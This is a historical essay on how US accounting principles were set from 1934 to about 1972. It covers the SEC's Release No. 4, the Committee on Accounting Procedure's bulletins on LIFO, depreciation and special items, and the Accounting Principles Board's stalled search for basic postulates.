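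The Securities Exchange Act of June 1934 put the new SEC in charge of the earlier Act and extended federal control to companies whose securities already traded on an exchange. Section 13(b), which Zeff quotes, said that the SEC "may prescribe" the following for those companies' regular reports:

- the form of the reports and the items to show in the balance sheet and earnings statement;
- the methods of valuing assets and liabilities;
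- the methods of working out depreciation and depletion, which is the using up of a resource such as a mine;
- how to separate recurring income from one-off gains, and operating income from investment income;
- when to prepare consolidated accounts.

This list covers almost everything that May's committee had wanted companies to decide for themselves. The SEC could have used it to require every listed manufacturer to depreciate its machines the same way. However, the word "may" gave the SEC a power but no duty, and the section didn't specify when the SEC should use that power or what it should consider first.

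### What the first filings revealed

At first, the regulators had few company accounts to examine. Blough recalled that few companies registered new securities in the first year, because the market was weak and they feared the penalties in the 1933 Act. But the 1934 Act required every company on a national exchange to register by 1 July 1935. More than 2,500 did, filing income statements for at least three years and more detail than most had ever published. Anyone could buy copies at ten cents a page, and analysts, bankers and journalists could now see how differently well-known companies kept their accounts.

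Carman Blough became the SEC's first chief accountant in December 1935. In *Some Accounting Problems of the Securities and Exchange Commission*, a speech to New York accountants in January 1937, he said he knew of no satisfactory definition of "generally accepted accounting principles". The best definition he could suggest was procedures that accountants followed so extensively that one might call them generally accepted. He feared that by this definition "it is difficult to name very many principles that are generally accepted". He had almost concluded that American accountants agreed on very little beyond the simple rules of double-entry bookkeeping.

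Blough supported this with a long list of examples from the SEC's files. When a company repaid its bonds early with money from a new issue, some accountants charged the leftover costs of the old bonds to surplus at once, some spread them over the years the old bonds would have run, and others spread them over the life of the new bonds. Some investment trusts, companies that hold other companies' shares, had counted gains on their shares as income until 1929. When the market fell, they began charging their losses to surplus instead. He said that in each example, some accountant had certified that the treatment followed accepted principles.

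The speech also casts doubt on the value of the replies to Whitney. In 1933 companies and their auditors had generally accepted the rule against charging costs to capital surplus, but Blough now found it "quite amazing" how often accountants still made such charges. One of the largest audit firms had told the SEC that it was accepted practice for a company to write up one class of assets and use the resulting surplus to write down another. In a December 1938 address that the SEC published, Blough's successor, William Werntz, took the same rule as his subject and said that questions involving surplus had continued to accumulate.

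Blough doubted that an accepted method was necessarily sound. He described how a bad precedent forms. An auditor gives way to a valued client on a point that seems too small to resign over. After this happens a few times at reputable firms, another accountant in a hurry copies the treatment without thinking it through. A textbook writer then mentions it as something accountants sometimes do, and others cite the textbook.

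### The dispute inside the SEC

In the same speech, Blough described four courses the SEC could have followed. It could have written rules for everything, which he called "a superhuman task" that would have produced many premature or unsound regulations. It could have ruled on each question as it came up and treated the ruling as binding afterwards, but he saw the same dangers in that. It could have pushed each company towards whatever presentation seemed best in its own case, which would have made accounts even less comparable. The fourth course, which the SEC had chosen, was to check whether a company's methods were generally recognised and require changes if they were not.

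This policy was easy to apply in extreme cases. Blough's staff would reject a balance sheet that listed government bonds as cash, even though one accountant had argued loudly for it. But they often met methods that they thought were wrong and that respected accountants used. For example, they might think it wrong to list treasury stock, the shares a company has bought back from its shareholders, as an asset, since a company cannot own part of itself in any useful sense. There was plenty of precedent for doing so, however, so they might let it pass as long as the company showed the shares on a separate line with their number and cost.

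Blough later wrote that two commissioners, both lawyers, thought the SEC should issue its own set of accounting principles and make companies follow it. Commissioner Robert Healy argued for SEC rules in *The Next Step in Accounting*, an address to the American Accounting Association, the accounting teachers' body, in December 1937. He said the trouble with accounting was that no body had ever had the authority to set standards. The SEC now had that authority, he argued, and was independent of those he called "special pleaders for their more lucrative clients". He said the SEC intended to issue rules on accounting subjects.

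The other commissioners either strongly opposed such a code or were unconvinced that the SEC should write one. One commissioner had argued in January 1937 that an agency's mere preference for one method did not justify taking the work from a profession able and willing to do it. But he added that the agency would eventually have to step in if the profession failed.

Some doubted that there were many rules to write. *Developments in Accounting Theory* (1937) concluded from the Exchange correspondence that accountants could in practice establish only a very few fundamental principles. That may be right, but Healy's case did not depend on finding any. An authority can require one treatment of treasury stock without proving that it follows from a fundamental principle.

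Blough sided with the profession, but he used the threat of SEC rules to make it act. In his January speech he said the SEC was reluctant to prescribe principles "except as a last resort". That autumn, at the Institute's fiftieth anniversary meeting, he told its members that the SEC would reduce the differences in accounting practice if they did not.

### Accounting Series Release No. 4

In April 1937 the SEC began publishing opinions on accounting questions as Accounting Series Releases (SEC, 1968). It settled the commissioners' dispute with the fourth release, on 25 April 1938.

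The SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting* says the Northern States Power case had painfully stretched the idea that a company could disclose a questionable accounting method instead of correcting it. Release No. 4 allowed disclosure instead of correction only if the method had "substantial authoritative support" and the SEC had not already published a contrary view.

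| Does the method have substantial authoritative support? | Has the SEC already published a contrary position? | Result if the SEC objects to the method |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | The company must correct its accounts |
| Yes | No | The company may keep the method if it discloses it |
| Yes | Yes | The company must correct its accounts |

If a method had no such support, the SEC would presume that the accounts were misleading if the matter was material, meaning important enough to affect a reader's judgement. Explaining the method in a footnote or in the auditor's report would not change this. For example, a company that listed its government bonds as cash would have to reclassify them, however clearly it had disclosed what it did.

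If a method did have support but the SEC preferred another, the SEC would accept disclosure. This applied, for example, to a company that listed treasury stock as an asset, as long as the SEC had published nothing against the practice.

Support was not enough once the SEC had taken a position in a rule, a regulation or another official release, including a published opinion of its chief accountant. If the SEC had announced that treasury stock was not an asset, the same company would have had to change its next balance sheet, even if half the accountants in the country still agreed with the company. But the SEC could not reject a supported method because of an objection it had not already published.

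Blough pointed out that the SEC kept the right to decide whether a method had enough support. The release did not define the phrase or specify whose authority counted. It also required "substantial" rather than "general" support, so rival companies could use conflicting methods, such as FIFO and LIFO, if each method had reputable defenders. The release therefore let the SEC reject the worst methods, but it did little to make different companies' accounts comparable.

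In this respect the result was close to May's plan. Companies still chose among acceptable methods, and Storey thinks the SEC's efforts had much the same results as the voluntary programme would have. The main difference was legal force. The Exchange had asked companies to report any departure from the five principles, whereas the SEC could now refuse accounts that used an unsupported method even if the company disclosed it.

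The release did not mention the Institute, but a formal recommendation from this national body of accountants was an obvious way to show the SEC that a method had authority behind it. Blough wrote that the release opened the way for the SEC to recognise such recommendations. The Institute could thus gain a large say over companies' accounts even though no law or order appointed it.

### Why the SEC held back

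Blough's main argument was that the job was too big for his staff. Many questions from companies needed an immediate answer, which left no time for long research or for consulting leading accountants. This explains why the SEC did not publish a complete code in 1935 better than it explains the decision in 1938. By Blough's own account, the SEC had hired able accountants quickly because the Depression had made them available. It also did not need a complete code to stop companies from charging losses to capital surplus, since it could have done that in a single release.

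The SEC could also rely on auditors. Its rules required independent accountants to certify most of the financial statements that companies filed. Blough said that in practice this left those accountants responsible, within limits, for how the figures were presented. They saw the problems every day and knew their clients' businesses better than an official in Washington could, so they had the expertise to write good rules. But their clients paid them, and Blough's story of how a bad precedent forms starts with an auditor who gives in to a client. Healy therefore had reason to doubt that auditors were independent enough to write good rules.

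A less flattering explanation is that the arrangement let the SEC avoid blame. Leonard Savoie, the Institute executive who oversaw the APB, wrote in 1974 that leaving the detailed rules to a private body allowed the SEC to keep a small accounting staff and divert "almost all criticism and some pressures" to that body. Zeff quotes him alongside Charles Horngren, an APB member who complained that the SEC treated the board as lower management. Both men had reason to resent the SEC, and they were describing a system more than thirty years old. Their accounts help explain why the SEC kept the arrangement, but they are weak evidence of why the commissioners chose it in 1938.

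The simplest explanation for the original decision may be that too few commissioners wanted the SEC to write an accounting code. Blough remembered only two of the five supporting one. He was recalling this almost thirty years later, after serving as the Institute's director of research, so he may have made the case for the profession look stronger than it did at the time. Still, the release reads like the work of a divided commission. Healy's side got a ban on unsupported methods and a procedure for outlawing others one at a time. The other commissioners avoided a code, and the SEC kept all its legal power, so it could change its mind if the accountants did nothing.

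The large audit firms took that possibility seriously. Around the time of the release, several of them began meeting informally to see whether they could agree on principles they would all follow. They expected the SEC to accept anything they agreed on as having substantial authoritative support, because together they audited so many of the companies that filed with it.

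## What did the Committee on Accounting Procedure achieve, and what did it leave undone?

The audit firms that had been meeting informally soon decided that their recommendations would have more influence if they came from the Institute. Because the Institute had little money, each firm agreed to pay an equal share of the cost for several years. In the autumn of 1938 the Institute's Council created a new Committee on Accounting Procedure (CAP) with 21 members and gave it authority to issue statements on accounting principles. The members included Blough, who had left the SEC.

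### Twenty-one part-time members

Most members were partners in audit firms who served part-time. According to Zeff's *The Work of the Special Committee on Research Program* (2001), every major firm had a representative, between two and four members were academics, and all of them were certified public accountants. The Institute never appointed anyone from industry because its leaders thought that an accountant who went to work for a company had "left the profession". Companies therefore had no vote on the rules they had to follow, although the auditors they paid did.

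A bulletin needed a two-thirds majority. If all 21 members voted, that meant 14 in favour, so eight could block it.

The first director of research was a university professor who gave the committee half his time. Blough took over as full-time director in 1944, but he and his small staff also served many other Institute committees.

At their first meeting, the committee's members considered writing a comprehensive statement of accounting principles. They thought it might take five years and feared that the SEC would lose patience and write its own rules first. So they agreed to take up the most urgent disputes one at a time, which some of them called "a decision to put out the brush fires before they created a conflagration".

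This choice dropped the short list of principles at the centre of George O. May's 1932 plan. The main part of the plan that survived was the company's freedom to choose its methods. Storey found this puzzling because May, as vice-chairman, led the CAP in its early years. He suggests that May may have expected the answers to separate problems to add up to something coherent later. A simpler explanation, based on Blough's memory of the first meeting, is that the members thought they had no time.

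### What the bulletins did

The committee published 51 numbered Accounting Research Bulletins between 1939 and 1959. Eight dealt only with terminology, and the other 43 dealt with accounting itself. Some sources give lower totals; Zeff counts 48 because he stops at 1957, before the last three were published.

Bulletin 43, issued in 1953, revised the earlier bulletins and grouped them by subject. The committee had begun the revision in 1949 as another attempt at a comprehensive statement, but soon abandoned that goal. Bulletin 43 therefore remained a collection of separate opinions, and the reasoning behind some of them was inconsistent.

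The bulletins did not bind the Institute's members, but the committee warned that anyone who departed from them would have to justify doing so. They had more force in practice because the SEC's accounting staff tended to insist on them. The committee sent its drafts to the SEC's chief accountant for criticism and usually reached agreement with him. Blough recalled that the committee dropped at least one subject because the chief accountant's arguments persuaded its members.

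The committee's clearest success was against the worst practices. *A Statement of Accounting Principles*, a survey of current methods published in 1938 by two professors of accounting and one of law, disapproved of some methods but did not condemn them. It reported, for example, that a company might list a catastrophic loss among its assets, and that a new company might do the same with its accumulated losses. According to Storey, most of the questionable practices in the survey had disappeared by the late 1940s or early 1950s. He gives the Institute the main credit, with the SEC's support. That support mattered a great deal because the committee could not compel companies to do anything, but its bulletins gave auditors something to show clients who insisted on a bad method.

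The members found it much harder to choose between methods that respectable companies used. Bulletin 2, their first on a specific problem, dealt with the three treatments of leftover bond costs that Blough had described in 1937. The committee preferred to spread the costs over the years the old bonds would have run. It criticised charging them to surplus at once, but allowed this method because there was "too much support" for it in theory, practice and court decisions. It rejected only the third method, which Storey says few companies used.

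### LIFO and the tax law

Companies that processed metals, leather or oil held large stocks of raw materials whose prices rose and fell sharply. Under FIFO, a price rise gave them taxable profits that they had to spend on restocking, so many wanted to use LIFO. An Institute committee accepted LIFO for oil companies in 1936, but using it did not yet reduce anyone's tax bill.

In the Revenue Act of 1938, Congress let tanners and some metal processors use LIFO for their raw materials, and in the Revenue Act of 1939 it opened the method to any business. The 1939 Act also required a company using LIFO for tax to use it in reports to its owners and lenders. A company that wanted the tax saving therefore had to change its published accounts, and its auditor had to decide whether to approve them. Zeff credits Congress, rather than the accountants, with bringing LIFO into GAAP.

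More companies switched to LIFO as prices and tax rates rose during the Second World War. By the time the CAP published its main bulletin on inventories, Bulletin 29, in 1947, a ban on LIFO would have been expensive for its members' clients. A ban on FIFO would have forced many other companies to change their accounts and report lower profits. The committee accepted both methods and average cost. It rejected only the base-stock method, which values a minimum quantity of goods at a fixed old price. The Supreme Court had already refused to allow that method for tax in 1930.

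The bulletin advised companies to choose the method that most clearly reflected their income for the period. Storey calls this advice "high-sounding but useless". He thinks the committee could have specified the conditions that suited each method. That would have helped readers of accounts, but any condition that barred a company from using LIFO in its published accounts would also have barred it from using LIFO on its tax return. Under the bulletin, companies could use whichever of LIFO and FIFO they preferred.

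### Which losses belong in net income?

Before the SEC existed, a company that earned $3 million and lost $2 million on an old factory could charge the loss to surplus and report a profit of $3 million. The SEC's accounting staff wanted such a company to report $1 million. They held the "all-inclusive" view that net income should include every gain and loss of the year. Otherwise, managers could decide which losses were unusual and leave them out, and a company's reported profits over ten years could add up to more than it had earned.

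Most CAP members wanted net income to show how the ordinary business had performed. If the company has no more old factories to scrap, $3 million is a better guide to next year's profit than $1 million. The disagreement was not only between strict regulators and obliging auditors, because the American Accounting Association, the teachers' body, sided with the SEC until 1957 and then moved towards the committee's view.

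In Bulletin 32, of December 1947, the committee told companies to keep large unusual items out of net income if including them would mislead readers. The SEC's chief accountant, Earle King, responded in a public letter that the SEC had authorised its staff to object to misleading accounts even if they followed the bulletin, which meant an auditor could now follow the Institute's guidance and still have a client's accounts refused.

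The SEC proposed in 1950 to write the all-inclusive view into its regulations. The Institute objected, and the two sides agreed that a company could show "special items" at the bottom of its income statement, below net income. The company with the old factory could report net income of $3 million, subtract the $2 million loss, and finish with a separate total of $1 million.

The SEC thus got the loss onto the income statement, where readers would see it, and the committee kept it out of net income. The committee still preferred that such items be charged to surplus, but it accepted the new layout as an alternative, which gave companies another way to present the same loss. In 1966 the committee's successor finally required companies to include nearly all such items in net income.

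### Depreciation and post-war prices

Prices rose steeply when wartime controls ended, which made depreciation look too low. If a firm depreciates a $50,000 van over five years and pays out all its reported profits, it will have kept back only $50,000 when a new van costs $75,000. Basing depreciation on replacement cost would raise the annual charge from $10,000 to $15,000. If the firm earns $12,000 a year before depreciation, it would then report a loss of $3,000 instead of a profit of $2,000.

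Many managers wanted the higher charge because, they argued, depreciation on original cost exaggerated their profits. Unions were demanding higher wages at the time, and much of the public thought business was making too much money. Storey cites a 1947 survey for the Controllership Foundation in which people guessed that companies made profits of 10 to 30 per cent of sales. Only about a third of those interviewed had ever seen a profit and loss statement. United States Steel acted on the managers' argument in its 1947 accounts, adding $26.3 million to the depreciation it had calculated on original cost.

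The CAP rejected this. In Bulletin 33, also issued in December 1947, it told companies to keep basing depreciation on cost. They could explain the problem in notes or set aside part of their reported profit for replacing equipment, but they could not reduce the profit itself. The committee repeated its position in an October 1948 letter, and the SEC supported it. United States Steel dropped the extra charge that year and instead wrote off original cost faster.

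The managers lost, and companies could not use replacement cost as an alternative in their main accounts. Yet it had much in common with LIFO, since both charge recent, higher prices against sales. An accountant could defend treating them differently because LIFO uses prices the company has actually paid, whereas a company may never buy the replacement asset. Tax law probably mattered too. It had never allowed a deduction for replacement cost, so the committee could forbid the method without raising anyone's tax bill.

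The argument inside the profession continued after Bulletin 33. By the end of the 1940s, May himself had come to doubt conventional cost accounting. During the 1950s Garrett Burns, who represented the audit firm Arthur Andersen & Co. on the CAP, led an attempt to issue a bulletin in favour of revaluing assets upwards. Zeff found in the committee's minutes that a negative signal from the SEC's chief accountant ended the attempt, which shows that the SEC could stop a change without publishing an objection.

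### Why recording accepted practice preserved alternatives

The CAP's test for an accounting principle made it hard to eliminate a popular method. Bulletin 7 explained that accounting rules begin as postulates drawn from experience and reason, and become principles only after they have proved useful and are generally accepted. If half of all companies used one method and half used another, both would pass. The test let the CAP reject a rare method, as it did in Bulletin 2, but gave it no basis for choosing between two common ones. It also made it hard to recommend a better method that nobody had tried.

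The voting rule had a similar effect. Suppose the clients of eleven members use one method and the clients of the other ten use another. The committee would need 14 votes to forbid either method, so at least three members would have to vote against their own clients' practice. A bulletin that permits both might pass unanimously. Members had also approved these methods in signed audit reports, and a ban would suggest that they had been wrong to do so. Storey says that some of the most urgently needed bulletins never appeared because they could not get enough votes.

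The SEC's Accounting Series Release No. 4 helped to protect any method the committee had permitted, because a bulletin that allowed two methods gave both substantial authoritative support. By the 1950s accountants had fewer plainly bad methods to worry about and a growing number of acceptable ones.

It is hard to tell how much members were protecting their clients. Blough wrote in a 1958 memorandum that he had very seldom seen a member defend a method to satisfy an important client. But Weldon Powell, a partner at Haskins & Sells who had joined the CAP in 1954, surprised his colleagues that year by telling them he would not support a bulletin that changed accounting procedures unless he knew his clients were in favour. Both men may have been describing the same behaviour, since an auditor who works with a client for years can sincerely come to share its opinion.

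Blough's memorandum also reported that some members felt they had to consult their firms before taking a position, so partners who had not heard the committee's discussion tended to make the decision.

The large firms did not agree on the goal either. Arthur Andersen, which had many regulated utilities among its clients, wanted companies to use the same methods. Price Waterhouse and Haskins & Sells thought managers should choose methods to suit their own circumstances, and that the committee had no right to force them to change. More staff and time would have helped the CAP write better bulletins, but probably wouldn't have resolved this disagreement.

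The American Accounting Association started with general principles, an approach the CAP rejected in 1938. It published a statement of principles in 1936, revised it three times and tried to keep its recommendations consistent. In 1954 it proposed a specific solution to the inventory problem instead of accepting nearly every method. Storey thinks the Association influenced practice indirectly, by teaching future accountants, but had almost no immediate effect. Its statements gave practitioners little help with actual cases, and they had no backing comparable to the SEC's support for the CAP's bulletins. The CAP might therefore have gained little by starting with general principles, unless it could also persuade firms to apply them.

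### Leonard Spacek's attack

Leonard Spacek, the managing partner of Arthur Andersen, was the committee's most forceful critic. In speeches from 1956 he accused the profession of applying "antiquated accounting principles" and of misleading investors by letting companies treat similar transactions differently. In January 1957 he went further and questioned whether accountants were independent enough to serve the public. John Carey, the Institute's executive director, later wrote that Spacek had accused the committee of giving in to industry on an important principle without public discussion. Spacek's attacks on railroad accounting also led to a congressional hearing.

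No leading accountant had criticised the Institute like this in public before. The Institute appointed a special committee to investigate the charges, and six weeks later the committee reported that nobody had yielded to improper influence. According to Spacek's later account, the leadership then asked the Council to expel him, without success. He threatened to take his firm out of the Institute.

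The investigation did not answer Spacek's more general complaint, because even if members voted honestly for two conflicting methods, investors still could not compare the companies that used them. Spacek also objected that the bulletins gave too little of the committee's reasoning. Storey agrees that, after the first few, they generally stated conclusions without the arguments for and against. A company that disagreed with a bulletin could not tell which argument it had to rebut.

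In August 1957 Spacek proposed that the Institute set up an accounting court to hear disputes over accounting principles. The court would publish its reasons, so that anyone could see why a view had prevailed and challenge it later. Supporters of the CAP's method compared it with the common law, in which judges build up principles case by case. Storey thought this a poor comparison, because members of the CAP kept their clients, while a lawyer who becomes a judge gives his up.

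Spacek offered less guidance on how a court should decide. He wanted principles that were fair to shareholders, managers, workers and consumers. When he repeated this in 1958, a member of the Institute's research staff asked how anyone could establish that a single principle was fair to all four groups. Shareholders and workers might well disagree about whether depreciation should rise with prices. Spacek himself wanted accounts to reflect changing prices, which the CAP had ruled against.

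### The Appalachian Power case

In 1959 three electricity companies went to court against the committee over its 1958 revision of Bulletin 44, which covered depreciation and tax. *The AICPA injunction case* (Arthur Andersen, 1960) documents the dispute.

Since 1954 companies had been able to depreciate equipment faster on their tax returns than in their published accounts. Suppose a company deducts $10 million of depreciation on its tax return and $6 million in its accounts. At a 50 per cent tax rate, the extra $4 million saves it $2 million of tax this year, but it will pay more in later years, when its tax deductions shrink. The revised bulletin generally required the company to record the postponed $2 million as an expense at once. That left the question of where to put the matching entry on the balance sheet.

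Appalachian Power, Ohio Power, and Indiana & Michigan Electric counted postponed tax as part of owners' equity. The CAP prepared a letter to the Institute's members calling this improper. Removing $5 million of postponed tax from a utility's reported equity of $40 million, for example, would reduce it to $35 million and make the utility look more heavily indebted. The companies said the letter would damage their credit and limit their growth, and complained that the committee had skipped its usual step of circulating a proposed opinion for comment.

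They asked a federal court in New York to bar the Institute from distributing the letter. The court refused in May, and the companies lost their appeal on 17 June. In *Appalachian Power Co. v. American Ins. of Certified Public Accountants* (1959), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that courts may not control how a private organisation expresses its honest views. It found that the Institute had breached no duty to the companies. The judges wrote that a professional body would lose "all utility" if anything other than its members' intellectual conclusions controlled what it said. In November, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

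The judges' ruling protected the Institute from companies that disliked its opinions, but it also meant that companies could not use the courts to make the Institute follow its own procedures. The judges did not decide whether postponed tax belonged in equity, or whether the committee had been wise to skip its consultation. The lawsuit is good evidence of the committee's influence, because three large utilities thought a letter with no legal force could make it harder for them to borrow.

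### Alvin Jennings's proposal

The Institute had begun looking for a replacement for the CAP well before the lawsuit. In October 1957 its incoming president, Alvin Jennings, proposed a new approach in a speech to the annual meeting in New Orleans. Jennings was the managing partner of another large audit firm, Lybrand, Ross Bros. & Montgomery. He said it was "baseless" to suggest that the profession had widely lost its independence, but he thought the CAP sometimes acted too quickly under pressure and then had trouble reversing itself.

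He suggested a small, full-time research organisation, ideally with "five or six Carman Bloughs" on its staff. It would keep re-examining the basic assumptions of accounting, consult widely, and draft authoritative statements. Industry and the profession would share the cost. Unlike the bulletins, each statement would bind members if the Institute's Council approved it by a two-thirds majority.

Jennings regarded the development of accounting principles as "in the nature of pure research". Zeff thinks Jennings may also have wanted to restrain Spacek and to answer a growing belief that the American Accounting Association was overtaking the Institute. In December the Institute appointed a committee to study the proposal. The committee included Spacek and the SEC's chief accountant, and its report led to the Accounting Principles Board in 1959.

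Research could help answer questions such as whether investors predict profits better when unusual losses are left out. It was less likely to help with LIFO, because companies already understood both methods and wanted to keep the one that suited them.

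## Why did the Accounting Principles Board's search for basic principles stall?

In September 1958, the committee that studied Alvin Jennings's proposal finished a plan for the Institute to settle the basic assumptions of accounting first and then derive its rules from them. The Accounting Principles Board (APB) replaced the CAP a year later. In 1962, the APB rejected the first attempt to carry out the plan and went back to taking problems one at a time.

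The plan addressed a long-standing problem. Auditors had been certifying since the 1930s that accounts followed accepted principles, yet King (1951), then the SEC's chief accountant, had to ask where anyone could find an authoritative statement of those principles.

### The Powell Committee's plan

The committee was officially the Special Committee on Research Program, but accountants usually call it the Powell Committee after its chairman, Weldon Powell. Its plan, in the AICPA's *Report to Council of the Special Committee on Research Program*, had four levels:

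- Postulates: a few basic assumptions, which would come from the economic and political environment and from the customs of business.
- Principles: a fairly broad set, built on the postulates and similar in scope to the American Accounting Association's statements.
- Rules: guides for specific situations, on the kinds of subjects the CAP's bulletins had covered.
- Research: independent study to support the other three.

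To choose between FIFO and LIFO, for example, the board might start by assuming that most businesses expect to keep going. It would then work out what profit means for a business that has to restock, and only after that write a rule for inventory, whereas the CAP had started with the rule.

A permanent research staff would publish its studies under its director's name, as tentative work that did not commit the board. The board would accept a study as the basis for a pronouncement, reject it or put it aside. The committee wanted the staff to start with one study of postulates and one of broad principles. Once the board adopted the results, they would be the foundation for everything it issued later. However, the committee let the board act on a problem without waiting for a study.

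The committee expected the programme to eventually cost about $250,000 a year. Jennings had wanted industry to share the cost, but the committee thought the profession should pay for all of it.

### What the members disagreed about

Zeff studied the committee's minutes and letters and found that its members continued the CAP's old quarrels. Powell began by sending the others thirteen questions. Only two concerned Jennings's proposal, while five were about whether all companies should use the same accounting principles.

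Dudley Browne, comptroller of Lockheed Aircraft, thought uniformity would turn accounting into "a clerical process". He was probably the first person from industry on such a senior Institute committee. Powell called uniformity desirable but not essential. He also asked whether uniformity mattered more or less than each company's consistency from year to year, the choice George O. May had posed in 1932. Blough answered that the two were not alternatives.

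At the first meeting, in March 1958, the members argued about postponed tax, which three electricity companies later went to court over. Leonard Spacek said there was only one right way to account for it. Powell and Paul Grady, a partner at Price Waterhouse, believed an auditor could approve a company's accounts whether or not they recorded the postponed tax. Andrew Barr, the SEC's chief accountant, said the same auditor could not approve both treatments.

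Nearly all the members agreed that the Institute should start with postulates, but they had different ideas of what a postulate was. Powell and Grady had studied under A. C. Littleton, a professor at the University of Illinois who derived theory from patterns in accounting practice. Spacek wanted to start instead with "objective standards" and use them to identify which practices were wrong. Zeff could not tell from the minutes whether the committee meant its postulates to describe practice or to prescribe it, and thinks nobody raised the question.

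The difference mattered a great deal when prices rose. A study group's 1952 report, which May largely drafted, had listed as a postulate that accountants may ignore changes in the value of money. Under this assumption, a firm can base a van's depreciation on what it paid for the van. Spacek thought a company had made a profit only if it had first preserved its capital, allowing for changes in prices. A board that started from his assumption would reach a different depreciation figure for the same van.

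Powell's draft report exposed the disagreement. He described postulates as the assumptions "upon which accounting practices are based", which probably sounded to Spacek like another survey of current practice. Spacek sent him an angry six-page letter. The final report omitted the phrase, but Powell kept a sentence saying the Institute should rely on persuasion rather than compulsion.

Spacek also drafted a comment to attach to the report, warning that board members might be biased by decisions they had already made in their own practices. Arthur Cannon, another member, persuaded him to withdraw it, arguing that anyone who sets up an organisation takes that risk. The report was therefore unanimous, but the new board still had to decide what the postulates were for.

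The Institute then gave most of the large firms' seats to their managing partners rather than to their technical experts. Its president expected them to make policy using facts that technicians supplied. May objected that board members should be "sources rather than channels of opinion", and Grady later called the decision a sad error. The managing partners were busy and had little time to work on theory together. The board held only two days of meetings in 1960, according to the Wheat Committee's report, *Establishing Financial Accounting Standards* (Wheat, Biegler and colleagues, 1972).

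### Postulates, principles and a holding gain

Maurice Moonitz, an accounting professor at Berkeley, became director of research in July 1960. His *Basic postulates of accounting* (Moonitz, 1961) proposed fourteen postulates. Some were observations about the economy, such as that people exchange most of the goods they produce rather than consume them. Others were closer to instructions. Littleton (2016), in an essay published long after his death, noted that Moonitz called five of the postulates "imperatives", but thought they were really objectives.

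Few accountants could object to the observation about exchange, but it did not tell them how to value an asset such as a warehouse. The second study, by Moonitz and another professor, Robert Sprouse, had to supply principles for doing so. *Tentative set of broad accounting principles for business enterprises* (Sprouse and Moonitz, 1962) departed from historical cost, the practice of keeping an asset on the books at what the company paid for it.

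Suppose a shop bought a unit for $14 and still holds it at the end of the year, when the supplier charges $16. Under historical cost, the shop keeps the unit at $14 and reports no profit until the unit sells. Sprouse and Moonitz wanted companies to value such stock at its current replacement cost. The shop would show the unit at $16 and report a $2 holding gain, which is a gain from owning something while its price rises. If it sold the unit for $20 the following year, it would report a further $4, rather than the $6 it would report under historical cost.

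This approach would have settled much of the dispute over LIFO. Two shops with identical units in stock would both value them at $16, whatever each had paid and whichever unit each claimed to have sold first. But it broke the 1932 rule against counting a profit before a sale, which had ruled out reporting write-ups as income. A supplier's price list is better evidence than a manager's opinion of what land is worth, but some assets have no price list.

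The project's advisers were divided. The summary of the proposed principles took up five pages, and the advisers' comments took up twenty-four (Littleton, 2016, *Broad Accounting Principles*). Some advisers supported the proposals, while others complained of weak reasoning and too little attention to what accounts were for. Littleton thought linking each principle to particular postulates would have helped. He also worried that reporting holding gains would weaken the rule that gains are recognized only after a sale.

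Several prominent advisers opposed publishing the study at all. The Powell Committee had agreed that advisers should have no veto and that the director should decide. Moonitz, who was the director and had co-written the study, published it.

In April 1962 the APB issued a short statement disowning both studies as "too radically different" from accepted principles "for acceptance at this time". Its members had reason to be cautious. The board's chairman was now Powell, who was reluctant to change accounting procedures without his clients' support. The SEC, which had already blocked the CAP's move towards upward revaluations, strongly defended historical cost. Adopting the study would probably have meant fighting the regulator whose support gave the board's pronouncements force.

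### The retreat to description

According to the SEC Historical Society's *Accounting Principles Board*, the board had no results after three years and turned to specific issues, as the CAP had done. The SEC encouraged the shift by asking the board to deal with practices that were causing trouble for investors. The APB issued three Opinions in 1964 and 1965, six in the next three years, and nine in the three years after that.

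The Board still sought a general statement of principles but stopped trying to derive one. Grady succeeded Moonitz as research director in August 1963 and compiled an inventory of the principles he could infer from current practice. The Institute published it in 1965. Because companies' practices conflicted, some of the principles conflicted too. Grady listed "diversity in accounting among independent entities" as one of the basic concepts. He still hoped to narrow the differences between companies, but thought they could not realistically come close to uniformity.

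The inventory sold more than 300,000 copies, according to the American Accounting Association's *Paul Franklin Grady*. Auditors could use it to look up whether other accountants accepted a method. But it only listed accepted methods, so it gave the board no basis for deciding which of them to abolish.

The Institute's own Seidman Committee, which examined the status of the board's Opinions, was not satisfied. It asked about generally accepted accounting principles, "Where are they inscribed, and by whom?" Its conclusions appeared in the AICPA's *Report of Special Committee on Opinions of the Accounting Principles Board* (1965), fourteen years after King had asked much the same question. The committee wanted the board to state the purpose of financial statements, the basic concepts behind them, and the principles that practices should follow.

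In October 1970 the board issued Statement No. 4, which it called "primarily descriptive, not prescriptive". The members said they had drawn the principles mainly from observing practice, rather than formally deriving them from the environment or objectives of accounting. The Wheat Committee counted 133 months from the start of the first research studies to Statement No. 4. The board's chairman, Philip Defliese, regarded the statement as no more than an important step.

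Statement No. 4 did not bind anyone either. A policy the Institute had adopted in 1964 required auditors to make sure that companies disclosed departures from the board's Opinions, but it did not cover the board's Statements.

### The research programme's record

The Wheat Committee also examined the rest of the research programme. The Institute authorised 24 studies between September 1959 and August 1967, and none after that. By the end of 1971 it had published 11 and abandoned three. The committee expected the other ten to appear eventually. Four of the published studies had appeared more than 50 months after they were authorised.

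Wheat and colleagues compared how long different types of author took, counting from the author's appointment:

| Author | Completed studies | Average time to completion | Average time so far on unfinished studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute staff | 3 | 22 months | 66 months |
| Academics | 5 | 39 months | 47 months |
| Practising accountants | 3 | 48 months | 63 months |

There are too few studies to rank the groups reliably. Without one very slow academic study and one very quick practitioner study, the average is 29 months for academics and 62 for practitioners. The staff look fastest only if one ignores their unfinished work, which had already taken three times as long as their completed studies.

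The committee blamed divided attention more than lack of ability. Professors had to teach and practitioners had to look after clients. The research staff spent 30 to 40 per cent of their effort in the last two years on drafting and other routine work for the board. Some studies also began late because they had no author. Finding one for the study of inventory pricing, one of the profession's oldest disputes, took 26 months.

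The board often went ahead without research. Leaving out minor Opinions, the committee counted how many followed a published Institute study:

| Period | Major Opinions after a study | Major Opinions without one |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 1968 | 5, including those on leases, pensions and income taxes | 2, on the investment tax credit and on reporting the results of operations |
| 1969–1971 | 3, including those on business combinations and intangible assets | 5, including those on earnings per share and convertible debt |

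Some of the research was old by the time the board used it. The Opinion on business combinations, for example, came 85 months after the study. At the start of 1972, the board's agenda included twelve substantial items that might have needed an Institute study, but only two were going to have one.

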